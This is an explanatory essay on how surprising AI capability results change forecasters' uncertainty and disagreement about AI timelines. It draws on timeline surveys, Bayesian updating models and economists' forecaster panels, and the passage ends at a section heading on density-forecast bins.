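# How capability surprises change disagreement and uncertainty about AI timelines

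## AI timelines, capability surprises, and the difference between uncertainty and disagreement

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do every job that people now do. AI researchers, professional forecasters, companies and government advisers make such forecasts, and many of them revise their dates when an AI system does something they did not expect. Accounts of these revisions usually give only the year by which a forecaster, or the median member of a group, thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. But a surprise can also make a forecaster more or less uncertain about her own date, and it can increase or reduce disagreement among forecasters. The date, the uncertainty and the disagreement can each change without the others.

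### What a timeline contains

A timeline is best given as a probability distribution over years, with one probability for arrival by 2030, another for arrival by 2040, and so on. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked many of them about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The averaged answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, the year newspapers and policy papers tend to repeat. The same averaged curve gave a 10% chance by 2027 and, as Adamczewski (2024) reports in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The middle 60% of the probability therefore covers 79 years, 16 before the median and 63 after it. The median year alone doesn't show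 this spread, and Adamczewski advises against reporting it by itself and prefers to give two points on the curve.

The median also depends heavily on exactly what forecasters are asked to predict. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for FAOL was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI, even though both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption, and a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation.

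Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a range of definitions. Some require machines that can do most economically valuable work, while others require a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution. Sarma and colleagues attribute only part of the disagreement over dates to these differences in definition. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still arrive at very different timelines.

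Even a careful definition can come with a condition that drops out of the headline. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. Its AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 under the same condition. Once the experts' remaining 20% comes back in, their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and the even-odds year slips to roughly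 2057. (This multiplies group medians together, so it is only approximate.)

### What counts as a surprise

A capability surprise is an AI result far from what forecasters had predicted for that date. How far is far depends on how wide a range of results they had allowed for, which suggests a standardised measure:

$$S = \frac{y - m}{s}$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $m$ is the earlier median forecast, and $s$ is the spread of the earlier forecast, such as its standard deviation. Suppose a forecaster's median forecast for a test score is 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score of 41% gives $S = 0.1$, which is no surprise, while a score of 70% gives $S = 3$. If her standard deviation were 30 points, a score of 70% would give only $S = 1$. A positive $S$ means faster progress than expected when forecasting scores, but slower progress when forecasting arrival dates, because a later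 date is a larger $y$.

The formula does not include the size of the advance. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows how much difference this makes. In it, 421 people forecast end-of-2025 results for company revenue and for AI on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems.

| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
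|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |

The score on FrontierMath rose twentyfold, and the median forecast was off by less than one point. Later respondents had an easier task, though, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the score to about 24% while the survey was still open. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 26 points, a large advance, but still fell seven points short of the forecast.

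The medians alone do not determine $S$, but between a third and two-fifths of respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If a person's forecast is normally distributed, this range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, so a result outside it means that $S$ was above 1.28 or below −1.28 for that person. By this test, revenue was the real surprise of 2025, because it fell outside more than two-fifths of the ranges, compared with the one-fifth expected from well-calibrated forecasts. The shortfall on SWE-bench Verified was only a mild surprise, since seven in eight ranges included the result.

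Slow progress can surprise people who had good reason to expect more. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at the length of software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length had historically doubled about every 210 days, but in 2025 it was doubling about every 135 days. Although progress had sped up, Greenblatt had seen decent arguments that AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025, and it had not. On balance, he took this as evidence that progress was slower than he had thought it might be.

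Whether a result is a surprise therefore depends on what each person expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most members of his expert panel expected. AI reached 40% a year before that date. The respondents in Epoch AI's table had foreseen this almost exactly, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The same result can give one group strong reason to change its forecasts and another group none, which matters a good deal for whether their views converge.

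The largest surprises so far have been in mathematics. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad earlier than forecasters in a 2022 tournament had expected. Forecasts for research mathematics were even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

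### Uncertainty, disagreement and the pooled distribution

Individual uncertainty is the spread of one forecaster's probability distribution. Disagreement, which economists also call cross-sectional dispersion, is the spread of central estimates across forecasters at one time. If ten people all give 2045 as their median year and all think anything from 2030 to 2090 is quite possible, they are very uncertain but do not disagree. If five of them were instead sure of 2030 and the other five sure of 2060, they would disagree sharply even though none of them was uncertain.

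Reports often blur uncertainty and disagreement because the same statistic is used for both. The interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, can describe one person's distribution or a group's answers. Adamczewski separates the two in his own summary of the 2023 survey, a summary that combines the questions on tasks and occupations. He shows uncertainty with the median expert's curve, which gives full automation a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The experts also disagreed with each other, and the middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

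The confidence band around an average forecast can narrow without forecasters becoming more certain or agreeing more. Grace and colleagues' band was narrower for 2023 than for 2022, but they warn that this reflects a larger sample, which gives a more precise estimate of the average, and that respondents' predictions had not converged.

When people want one forecast from many they often take the average of all the distributions, which gives the pooled distribution. One way to picture it is to pick a forecaster at random and then pick a year at random from her distribution. Its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) splits exactly in two, by a result known as the law of total variance. If forecaster $i$ of $N$ has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the means, then

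$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\mu_i-\bar{\mu})^2$$

The pooled variance equals the average individual variance plus the variance of the forecasters' means. Any year drawn from the pool differs from $\bar{\mu}$ by its difference from its own forecaster's mean plus that mean's difference from $\bar{\mu}$. Squaring this sum and averaging over the pool gives the two variance terms and a cross term, which is zero because the differences between each forecaster's years and her own mean average zero.

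If three forecasters have means of 2035, 2045 and 2070 and standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 years, their variances are 25, 100 and 400, which average 175. Their means average 2050 and differ from it by 15, 5 and 20 years. The squares of those differences are 225, 25 and 400, which average about 217. The pooled variance is the sum of the two averages, about 392, which gives a standard deviation of nearly 20 years. Disagreement accounts for about 55% of that variance. Three forecasters who all had a mean of 2050 and a standard deviation of nearly 20 years would produce the same pooled variance with no disagreement.

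Groups of forecasters differ widely in how much of their total variation comes from individual uncertainty and how much from disagreement. For the 339 experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), who answer questions about AI's progress and effects, each supplies roughly half. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to inflation forecasts and finds that individual uncertainty makes up nine-tenths of the total when inflation is at the central bank's target. Pooled spread is therefore a reasonable measure of a typical forecaster's uncertainty about inflation in those conditions, but it would seriously overstate a typical expert's uncertainty about AI.

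The identity holds only when the distributions are pooled by a plain average, and some analysts pool them differently. Adamczewski takes the median probability at each year, which always gave a more concentrated curve in his data. The identity is also useful only when a few extreme answers don't dominate the means and variances. When researchers in 2023 estimated the number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310, because a few people gave enormous numbers. If a forecaster thinks AI may never reach the stated level, their distribution has no finite mean. Percentiles are safer for such data, but the division into two parts then holds only approximately.

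### Four things a surprise can do

Uncertainty and disagreement can each rise or fall, which gives four possible outcomes if we ignore cases where either stays the same. The table gives an invented example of each outcome, starting from the three forecasters above.

| After the surprise | The three forecasts (mean ± standard deviation) | Average individual variance | Variance of the means | Pooled variance |
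|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2035 ± 5, 2045 ± 10, 2070 ± 20 | 175 | 217 | 392 |
| Both fall | 2033 ± 4, 2038 ± 7, 2049 ± 13 | 78 | 45 | 123 |
| Both rise | 2030 ± 8, 2045 ± 14, 2075 ± 25 | 295 | 350 | 645 |
| Uncertainty falls, disagreement rises | 2031 ± 4, 2041 ± 8, 2072 ± 14 | 92 | 305 | 397 |
| Uncertainty rises, disagreement falls | 2036 ± 10, 2042 ± 15, 2060 ± 23 | 285 | 104 | 389 |

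When a capability surprise reduces both disagreement and uncertainty, it has settled a question that divided forecasters. For example, a forecaster whose estimate was 2070 may have doubted that current methods could produce original mathematics. After seeing them do it, she moves most of the way toward the others' estimates, and everyone's range narrows. When both increase, the surprise has undermined the models forecasters were using. Each forecaster trusts her old estimate less, and their revised models lead them to more divergent estimates.

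When uncertainty falls while disagreement rises, the pattern looks like entrenchment. The two forecasters with early dates see a capability surprise as the breakthrough they were waiting for, while the forecaster whose date is 2070 sees one more narrow skill that leaves the hard part unsolved. All three become more certain. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* finds a similar pattern outside AI: when inflation is below the central bank's target, forecasters disagree more, but their individual uncertainty does not change.

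In the reverse pattern, the forecaster who predicted 2070 moves ten years closer to the others, who stay roughly where they were, but all of them admit they know less than they had thought.

In both mixed cases, pooled variance hardly changes, going from 392 to 397 or 389, and the average date moves by only two or four years. Someone who looked only at the pooled curve would conclude that very little had happened. A forecast can also change when its date barely moves. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

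A survey that records only each person's median year can show disagreement but not individual uncertainty, so it can't tell these outcomes apart. A repeated cross-section asks the same question of a largely different set of people each time, while a panel returns to the same people and so shows individual changes. Without a panel, a group's average or spread can change because its membership changed, which is called a composition effect. If the forecaster at 2070 fails to reply the second time, the average date falls from 2050 to 2040, the average individual variance from 175 to about 63, and the variance of the means from 217 to 25. The group would appear to have converged dramatically even though no forecaster had changed their mind.

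### The problem of scale

Even with perfect data, whether a surprise reduces disagreement can depend on whether disagreement is measured in years or in proportion to the expected wait. Suppose three forecasters expect AGI in 10, 20 and 40 years, and a surprise leads each of them to halve the time remaining, to 5, 10 and 20. The range between them falls from 30 years to 15, and the variance of their estimates falls by three-quarters. Yet the longest forecast is still four times the shortest, so in proportional terms they disagree exactly as much as before. The same applies to each forecaster's own uncertainty. If her range shrinks in step with her timeline, it covers fewer years but is just as wide relative to the wait she expects.

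Whether to measure disagreement in years or as a ratio depends on what forecasters learned from the surprise. If they disagree about how much work remains and learn that all work will go twice as fast, their estimates of the remaining time all halve, but their disagreement about the amount of work is unchanged. If they learn that five years' worth of the work is already done, they all subtract five years. Estimates of 10, 20 and 40 years become 5, 15 and 35, so the range is still 30 years, but the longest estimate is now seven times the shortest instead of four. The same happens if five years pass and nobody changes their predicted date.

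A similar problem arises in inflation forecasting. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, studied the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who give probabilities for ranges of future inflation. Individual variance, which measures the spread of one forecaster's probabilities, rises as the forecast climbs above the bank's 2% target. Distance from the target accounts for about 70% of the movement in average individual variance, so much of what looks like growing uncertainty is tied to the level of the forecast. Vansteenberghe corrects for this by dividing each forecaster's standard deviation by the value expected at that distance from the target. For AI timelines, the natural divisor is the time remaining from the date of the forecast.

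Comparing the spread of forecasts before and after a surprise requires measuring it both in years and as a proportion of the time remaining. For the expert panel of spring 2026, the 25% and 75% points for AGI were 26 years apart, or about 1.1 times the 24 years left until the median. If a later survey found a spread of 13 years with 12 left until the median, the experts' timelines would have shortened considerably, but they would be no more certain relative to the time remaining. A fall in both figures is good evidence that views have tightened, but a fall in years alone may only reflect shorter timelines.

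## What theory predicts when forecasters see surprising evidence

Most theories of how people should respond to evidence start from Bayes' rule. A forecaster gives each possibility a probability, multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, and rescales the results so they add up to one. Under this rule, a surprise can make her more or less certain, and can move her closer to other forecasters or further from them, depending on what she believed beforehand and how she thinks the evidence came about.

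In the simplest model, surprising evidence always reduces forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement. The model's assumptions are doubtful for AI timelines, and dropping them one at a time produces quite different predictions.

### One signal that everyone reads the same way

Suppose forecaster $i$ has a normal distribution for the arrival year $\theta$, with mean $m_i$ and variance $s_i^2$. A new AI result acts like a noisy reading of that year, $y = \theta + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v$. Everyone sees the same $y$ and agrees on $v$.

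Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves, one for the forecaster's earlier belief and one for the reading. Their exponents add, so the product is another bell curve whose precision (one divided by the variance) is the sum of the two precisions, $1/s_i^2 + 1/v$. Her new mean and variance are

$$m_i' = m_i + k_i\,(y - m_i), \qquad s_i'^2 = (1-k_i)\,s_i^2, \qquad k_i = \frac{s_i^2}{s_i^2+v}$$

The weight $k_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so her variance always falls. The reading $y$ affects her mean but not her variance, so a surprising result reduces her uncertainty by the same amount as an expected one.

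Forecasters who start with the same variance share the same $k$, so the gap between any two of them shrinks to $1-k$ times its old size. For example, two forecasters might start with estimates of 2035 and 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, and then see a reading of 2030 whose error has the same standard deviation. Then $k$ is one half, and their estimates move to 2032.5 and 2042.5. The gap falls from 20 years to 10, and both standard deviations fall to about 7 years.

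Forecasters who differ in confidence can instead move apart when they see the same evidence. Suppose two people both expect AGI in 2045, one with a standard deviation of 5 years and the other with 20. Both then see evidence that points to 2025, with a standard error of 10 years. The more confident forecaster moves to 2041 and the less confident one to 2029. Their forecasts are now 12 years apart, although each is more certain than before. A larger surprise would have separated them further.

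AI forecasters differ in confidence, so this second version is more realistic. A normal distribution also fits poorly, because timelines usually have a long tail of late dates. Treating the logarithm of the remaining wait as normal fixes much of this, and the same algebra applies, but the gaps between forecasters then shrink as ratios rather than as numbers of years. The most important assumption, though, is that everyone knows $v$.

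### Surprises that change the estimate of the noise

In practice a forecaster has to estimate from past errors how widely AI results scatter around a forecast. If the average of her $n$ squared errors is $\hat v$ and her next error is $e$, a simple new estimate is

$$\hat v' = \frac{n\,\hat v + e^2}{n+1}$$

Suppose a forecaster estimates the standard deviation of her errors from her track record. Her estimate rises whenever she misses by more than one standard deviation. A miss of three standard deviations raises it by 31% if she has ten past errors, but by only 4% if she has a hundred. AI forecasters tend to have short track records, so under this rule they have good reason to react strongly to large misses.

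Evidence still lowers uncertainty on average. By the law of total variance, a forecaster's variance today equals the variance she expects to have after seeing the evidence, plus the variance of her future mean. The second term can't be negative, so she never expects the evidence to raise her variance. Surprises can raise uncertainty without raising the average because they are rare, and the many results that turn out roughly as expected each lower it a little.

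*Understanding Uncertainty Shocks and the Role of Black Swans* (Orlik and Veldkamp, 2022) measures how large the effect can be. It models a forecaster who predicts next quarter's US GDP growth. Each quarter she re-estimates the whole probability distribution of growth, using only the figures available at the time. The distribution can be lopsided, with crashes more likely than equally large booms, and she must learn how lopsided it is. Her uncertainty is the standard deviation of her predicted distribution for next quarter's growth, which also reflects her doubts about the model's parameters.

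This uncertainty averaged 3.15 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.76. When Orlik and Veldkamp treated the parameters as known, the standard deviation fell to 0.02. The model held the size of the economy's underlying shocks constant, so nearly all the movement in uncertainty came from the forecaster revising her beliefs about the distribution. A version restricted to normal distributions produced swings about half as large.

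The rest comes from the tail of the distribution, where the extreme outcomes lie. Ordinary outcomes happen often, so a forecaster soon learns how common they are, but she must infer the chance of extreme ones from data that hardly contain any. A small change in her estimate of how lopsided the distribution is can then greatly change her estimate of that chance. The estimated probability that growth would be −10% or worse at an annual rate rose from 0.04% in early 2007 to over 18% in the third quarter of 2009.

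A forecaster's estimate of the risk of an extreme outcome can rise without an extreme result. In the early 1970s, a run of good quarters raised the forecaster's estimate of average growth. The old bad quarters then looked more extreme by comparison, so she also raised her estimate of the risk of a crash.

The assumption that forecasters don't know the true distribution is, if anything, more plausible for AI than for GDP. Orlik and Veldkamp's forecaster has decades of GDP data, while nobody has seen AGI arrive. A timeline forecaster has to judge the chance of a sudden acceleration or a long stall from the pace of earlier progress. However, the size of the effect doesn't carry over to AI. The basic model also can't be used to predict how disagreement would change, because every forecaster in it has the same data and beliefs.

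### A sceptic and an optimist

A forecaster may also be unsure whether AI progress is fast or slow. Suppose a sceptic gives fast progress a 5% chance and an optimist gives it 60%. Both then see a result that they agree is ten times as likely if progress is fast.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds, meaning the probability of the fast world divided by the probability of the slow one. The result multiplies everyone's odds by ten. The sceptic's odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, or a probability of about 34%. The optimist's odds rise from 3:2 to 15:1, or about 94%.

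The table also converts these beliefs into dates, on the assumption that AGI arrives around 2032 in the fast world (standard deviation 3 years) and around 2065 in the slow world (standard deviation 15 years).

| | Sceptic's chance of the fast world | Optimist's chance | Gap in points | Sceptic's date | Optimist's date | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 60% | 55 | 2063 ± 16 | 2045 ± 19 | 18 |
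| After one result | 34% | 94% | 59 | 2054 ± 20 | 2034 ± 9 | 20 |
| After a second such result | 84% | 99% | 15 | 2037 ± 14 | 2032 ± 4 | 5 |

After the first result, both forecasters expect earlier dates but disagree slightly more. The sceptic is less certain, because she has moved from near-certainty toward an even chance, and the optimist is more certain. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is $p(1-p)$. The sceptic's variance rises from 0.05 to 0.23 and the optimist's falls from 0.24 to 0.06. The average variance hardly changes, from 0.144 to 0.142, so a panel that published only its average uncertainty would not show either change.

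The sceptic had no reason to expect this beforehand. If the result had a 50% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 5% chance in the slow one, she would have given it only a 7% chance overall. In the other 93% of cases, her probability of the fast world would have fallen to under 3%, making her more certain. On average, then, the evidence lowers her uncertainty.

The gap between two forecasters doesn't simply grow with the strength of the evidence. If $o_1$ and $o_2$ are their odds and $L$ is the likelihood ratio (how many times likelier the result is in the fast world), a little algebra shows that for $L$ above 1 the gap in probability grows when

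$$L \, o_1 \, o_2 < 1$$

Here the product is $10 \times \tfrac{1}{19} \times \tfrac{3}{2}$, or about 0.8, so the gap grows. A moderate surprise can divide forecasters more than a large one. A result 13 times as likely in the fast world would have narrowed the gap, while one only 3.5 times as likely would have moved the forecasters to about 16% and 84%, a gap of 68 points.

The effect also depends on the direction of the surprise and on the forecasters' starting points. A disappointing result ten times as likely in the slow world would have moved the optimist to 13% and the sceptic to 0.5%, immediately reducing their disagreement. If both had started out doubtful, at 1% and 5%, the encouraging result would have moved them to 9% and 34%, increasing both uncertainty and disagreement.

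The optimist's odds are 28.5 times the sceptic's before the first result, after it and after the second. The gap between their log-odds stays at about 3.35 because the same evidence adds the same amount to each. So if the log-odds gap between two real forecasters changes, they saw different evidence or read it differently. The gap in percentage points can't be used this way, because it can change even when both forecasters read the same evidence the same way.

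The example is simplified to two possible worlds, and a forecaster who considered a range of possible rates of progress would update their forecast more smoothly. But the example makes few other assumptions, and many disputes about AI have roughly this form, such as whether current methods can go all the way to AGI. The doubtful assumption is that forecasters share the same likelihood ratio, since nobody has measured how often an AI system wins a mathematics medal in worlds where AGI is far away.

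### What a long shared record can and cannot settle

If similar results keep coming, the sceptic and the optimist will eventually agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general version of this in 1962. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums it up as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data".

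QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* proves the theorem for two people who see the same endless stream of data. They are "not too opinionated" if neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Each should then be certain that their forecasts of the whole future stream will converge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain of 75%, no number of tosses will bring them together.

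Convergence can be slow and uneven. In one of QuantEcon's examples, a sceptic starts out expecting a coin to land heads 11% of the time and an optimist expects 89%, while the true figure is 65%. After 600 tosses, their central estimates differ by about one percentage point, but the largest difference between their probabilities for any event is still 0.23, down from 0.99. QuantEcon also gives a small example in which both people expect the first observation to move their beliefs further apart, and the second observation removes the difference completely.

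For AI timelines, the premise about zero probabilities is fairly realistic. Few serious forecasters rule out everything their rivals expect, though someone who gives AGI no chance of arriving this century would violate it. The premise of common data is less realistic, because laboratory staff see results months before the public does and not all forecasters keep up with the news (economists study such delays with models of sticky and noisy information). The premise of an endless stream of evidence is the least realistic, since the question closes once AGI arrives, which could happen before converging forecasters reach agreement.

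The theorem also covers only predictions of the data, which for AI means future test scores, products and revenue. Forecasters mostly disagree about how far away AGI is, and those data give only indirect evidence of that.

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) models two people who watch the same endless series of public signals to learn which of several states the world is in. In the textbook version, each knows how often every signal occurs in every state, so both learn the true state and agree. The paper adds a slight doubt about those frequencies. Both people still come to agree about future signals, as Blackwell and Dubins proved, but they may never agree about the state.

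No matter how small the doubt is, it can take a form that leaves both people nearly certain they will always disagree. In one example, each person is almost sure that he will learn the truth and that the other will not. This happens because they expect slightly different signal frequencies, and each treats the frequency the other expects as a sign that the signals are worthless. If one person starts by giving a state a probability of one third and the other gives it two thirds, their final beliefs differ by at least about a third.

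In the AI version, people dispute whether a test measures anything important. Suppose the sceptic at 5% now also gives a 50% chance to the test being flawed, perhaps because its answers have leaked into the training data, while the optimist is sure it is sound. A sound test produces an impressive result 50% of the time in the fast world and 5% of the time in the slow one. A flawed test does so 50% of the time in either world.

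An impressive result now raises the sceptic's probability of fast progress only from 5% to 9%, while the optimist's still rises to 94%. The sceptic mostly learns that the test is bad, and her probability that it is flawed rises from 50% to 87%. A second impressive result raises her probability of fast progress by less than a percentage point, and no number of further results will take it above 9.5%. After many such results, both forecasters expect the same scores from the next AI system, but the optimist is almost certain that progress is fast and the sceptic is about 90% sure that it is slow.

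Acemoglu and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning with the example of a university president deciding on a promotion. The candidate's colleague tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. If the candidate had three articles in it, she would be impressed, and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a forecaster who sees AI get top scores on test after test may reasonably begin to doubt the tests.

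Slight doubts do not always prevent agreement. In the main example that Acemoglu and colleagues analyse, agreement still holds when the doubts have thin tails, as in a normal distribution, but fails when they have fat tails, which give extreme possibilities more probability. Uncertainty about the variance of a normal distribution is enough to give it fat tails. So the doubt that lets a surprise raise a forecaster's uncertainty can also prevent her from ever agreeing with others.

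Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that beliefs can come very close and stay close for a long time before they separate, if the doubts are small enough. AI forecasters have seen a few dozen major results at most, so they may never reach the later separation. But their doubts about benchmarks are large, and large doubts can keep beliefs apart from the start.

### Evidence that people read the same news differently

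Financial analysts' forecasts can be used to test whether real forecasters interpret the same news in the same way. In the normal model above, a common signal pulls each person's mean toward the same value $y$. Two forecasters may end up further apart, as the pair at 2045 did, but the one with the earlier date cannot move earlier while the other moves later. If that happens, they must have interpreted the news differently.

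Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, examined how stock analysts changed their earnings forecasts after public announcements. Neither these changes nor the relation between share prices and trading volume seemed consistent with everyone interpreting the announcements in the same way. Bamber, Barron and Stober, in *Differential interpretations and trading volume*, later supported one part of this. They used analysts' revisions after quarterly earnings to measure differences in interpretation, and found that these differences help explain trading that coincides with only small price changes.

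An earnings announcement is about as clear as public news gets, because it gives a dollar figure that feeds directly into the annual figure analysts are predicting. A mathematics medal is much more loosely linked to the arrival of AGI. If analysts interpret earnings announcements differently from one another, AI forecasters very probably interpret news like the medal differently too. For example, the data behind Greenblatt's downbeat reading of progress in 2025 also allowed other readings.

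### When forecasters move in opposite directions

The sceptic and the optimist both moved toward the fast world, so they did not polarise, even when the gap between them grew. Polarisation requires the person with the lower probability to lower it further while the other person raises theirs. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* shows that the same evidence polarises two people exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the other.

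Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, asked when polarisation, which psychologists had long treated as a clear sign of bias, can occur between two people who both apply Bayes' rule. The two people agree on which factors matter and on how likely each piece of evidence is under every combination of those factors. They may differ only in their starting beliefs about the factors.

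If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, polarisation is impossible, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both people. Polarisation becomes possible when something else also affects the evidence. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, two doctors are deciding which of two diseases a patient has, and a test shows high cholesterol. This result points to the first disease if the patient's blood sugar is low and to the second if it is high. Doctors who disagree about whether the patient's blood sugar is low or high will therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test.

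An AI forecast can have the same structure. Suppose a system reaches a record score by using a hundred times more computing power per problem than earlier systems. If computing will stay cheap and plentiful, this result has a 60% chance in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. If computing is about to become scarce, the chances are 20% in the fast world and 60% in the slow one, because heavy spending then suggests that developers have run out of cheaper ways to improve. Both forecasters accept these four numbers, but the optimist thinks computing has an 80% chance of staying plentiful, while the sceptic puts it at 20%. The result raises the optimist's probability of the fast world from 60% to 74% and lowers the sceptic's from 5% to 3%, so both become more certain and they disagree more.

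To see how common this is, Jern and colleagues chose starting beliefs and likelihoods at random. Between 4.8% and 11.7% of trials ended with the two people further apart in this sense, depending on the structure and how the numbers were drawn. We can't infer from these rates how often AI forecasters polarise, but they show that the effect isn't limited to a few contrived cases. Jern and colleagues caution that even when a rational explanation of a group's polarisation is possible, it isn't necessarily the right one.

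The premises suit AI timelines reasonably well in one respect, since a result nearly always depends on factors besides the pace of progress, such as money, computing power, the choice of test and the effort spent on it. The assumption that forecasters agree on all the likelihoods is much stronger, but relaxing it only makes polarisation easier.

People can even start with the same probability for an event and disagree after seeing the same evidence. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give a statement probabilities of 10% and 90%, and who both think a coin is fair. Both therefore give a 50% chance that either the statement is true and the coin lands heads, or the statement is false and the coin lands tails. When the coin lands heads, the first person's probability for this combined event falls to 10% and the second's rises to 90%. Similarly, two forecasters may have reached the same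 median year for opposite reasons, and a result that settles part of the argument can make their forecasts diverge.

Bayes' rule requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. If she expects next year's results to shorten her timeline, she should shorten it now. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesians therefore cannot predict which way their opinions will drift, whatever their background beliefs. He thinks people often can predict this, and can be rational in doing so, so he rejects some of the standard assumptions. On the standard view, a forecaster whose predicted dates move earlier year after year has either met a run of real surprises or been reacting too slowly.

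### Predicted signs

A capability surprise can trigger several of these mechanisms at once, and their effects can cancel out. The signs below apply to each mechanism acting alone.

| Mechanism | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Shared signal of known precision, equal confidence | Falls, by the same amount whatever the result | Falls by a fixed factor |
| Shared signal of known precision, unequal confidence | Falls | Falls or rises; a large surprise can separate people who had agreed |
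| Unknown variance or tail risk | Rises after a large surprise, falls slightly after an ordinary result | No prediction if everyone has the same data and model |
| Two regimes, shared likelihood ratio | Rises for people who move closer to even odds, falls for those who move further from them | May rise at first, then falls as similar results accumulate; the log-odds gap stays constant |
| Long shared record, no one ruling out what others think possible | Usually falls as the record grows | Falls in the end for forecasts of the data, though not at every step |
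| Doubt about what the evidence measures | Rises or falls | Can rise and remain high, even when people agree about future results |
| Shared model, different beliefs about another factor | Falls for polarised forecasters who began on opposite sides of 50% | Rises if they polarise, falls if they move toward each other |

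## How economists measure uncertainty and disagreement in forecaster panels

To test these predictions, researchers need to measure uncertainty and disagreement separately, in the same people, before and after a surprise. Economists have collected such data on inflation and growth since 1968. They have argued for decades about whether disagreement in a panel indicates how uncertain its members are.

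### Two surveys of professional forecasters

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started the first such survey in late 1968, mailing it every quarter to people who analyse business conditions for a living. The survey ended in early 1990 as participation fell, but the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia revived it later that year as the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Since 1999, the European Central Bank (ECB) has run a quarterly survey of the same name, asking forecasters at financial and non-financial institutions about inflation, GDP growth and unemployment in the euro area. Rich, Song and Tracy (2012), in *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, counted 75 active members in the ECB panel, of whom about 60 answered in an average quarter.

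Both surveys collect point and density forecasts and make the answers public (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022, *Surveys of Professionals*). A point forecast is a single number, such as 2% inflation. For a density forecast, the questionnaire lists ranges of possible outcomes, called bins, and the respondent divides 100 percentage points of probability among them.

Forecasters' point forecasts are fairly consistent with their density forecasts. In a special ECB questionnaire in 2008, three-quarters of the forecasters said their point forecast was the mean of their density forecast. Economists can therefore measure disagreement from the point forecasts and uncertainty from the density forecasts.

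### From bins to a spread

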